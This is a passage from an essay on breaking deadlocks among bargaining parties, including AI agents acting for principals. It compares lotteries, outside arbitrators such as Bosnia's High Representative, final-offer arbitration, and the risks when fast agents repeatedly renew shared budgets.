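If the seven ordinary proposals pass, A gains 420 and B loses 210, which is better for both than their expected result in the lottery. This compromise also has the highest total. Both sides would prefer it to the lottery as long as A's chance of winning the draw was between about 44% and 70%, assuming neither side minds risk.

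The draw treats principals equally, but each side has an incentive to make losing worse for the other. A could add proposals that would be disastrous for B, so that B would concede more to avoid the draw. Entrenched limits on losses should therefore apply to the draw too. Sybil identities would give a principal extra chances to win, and whoever runs the random-number generator could rig the result unless everyone can verify it.

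A single draw can also have large consequences. In January 2018, officials in Virginia settled a tied election by drawing a name from a bowl, which gave Republicans a 51–49 majority in the state's lower house. Luck would average out much more for a permanent minority that faces hundreds of small decisions than it does in a single draw.

### Outside arbitrators

Bosnia's vetoes regularly block legislation, but a foreign diplomat called the High Representative can override them. The High Representative oversees the civilian side of the 1995 peace agreement. In 1997 the international body that supervises the agreement gave the office power to impose laws and dismiss officials. In 1998 the High Representative imposed common licence plates, which no longer revealed which part of the country a car came from. This made it safer to travel through areas where another group was the majority.

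The arrangement favours whichever side expects the arbitrator to agree with it, since that side gains little by compromising. Politicians can also take popular, uncompromising positions and leave the High Representative to impose the unpopular solution. Accountability is weak because Bosnians do not elect the High Representative. In June 2004 Paddy Ashdown, then High Representative, dismissed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials at once. The governments that select such an arbitrator can also use the office for their own purposes.

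Final-offer arbitration, which American baseball uses for some salary disputes, gives the parties more reason to compromise. Each side submits one offer, and the arbitrator must choose between them. Suppose the arbitrator chooses the one with the higher total. If A proposes all ten measures, which total 120, B loses by proposing none but wins by proposing the seven ordinary ones, which total 210. The arbitrator still needs reliable information about stakes. For agents, the parties could name the arbitrator before any dispute arises and pay the fee from a fund that neither side controls.

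### When bargaining is fast

Agents may settle in seconds what takes legislators weeks, so a group of agents might spend less time in a harmful default before it reaches an agreement. But fast agents can decide more often, and each decision could end in deadlock. If a cluster renews its budget every hour and 1% of renewals fail, there is a 21% chance of at least one failure each day. A legislature with the same failure rate and an annual budget would face one failure a century on average.

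A harmful default also takes effect before people can respond. If a budget lapses at two in the morning and the agents keep rejecting each other's offers, jobs may stay stopped until someone wakes up. Because agents act so quickly, a majority can repeat a take-it-or-leave-it threat every hour, and a minority that cannot survive even a short stoppage will have to accept each time.

Continuing the old shares at first would protect principals from sudden lapses and threats. But if the old shares continued indefinitely, anyone who preferred them would have no reason to negotiate. A collective could let them continue for two days, alert the principals at once, and hold a lottery or call in an arbitrator if there was still no agreement.
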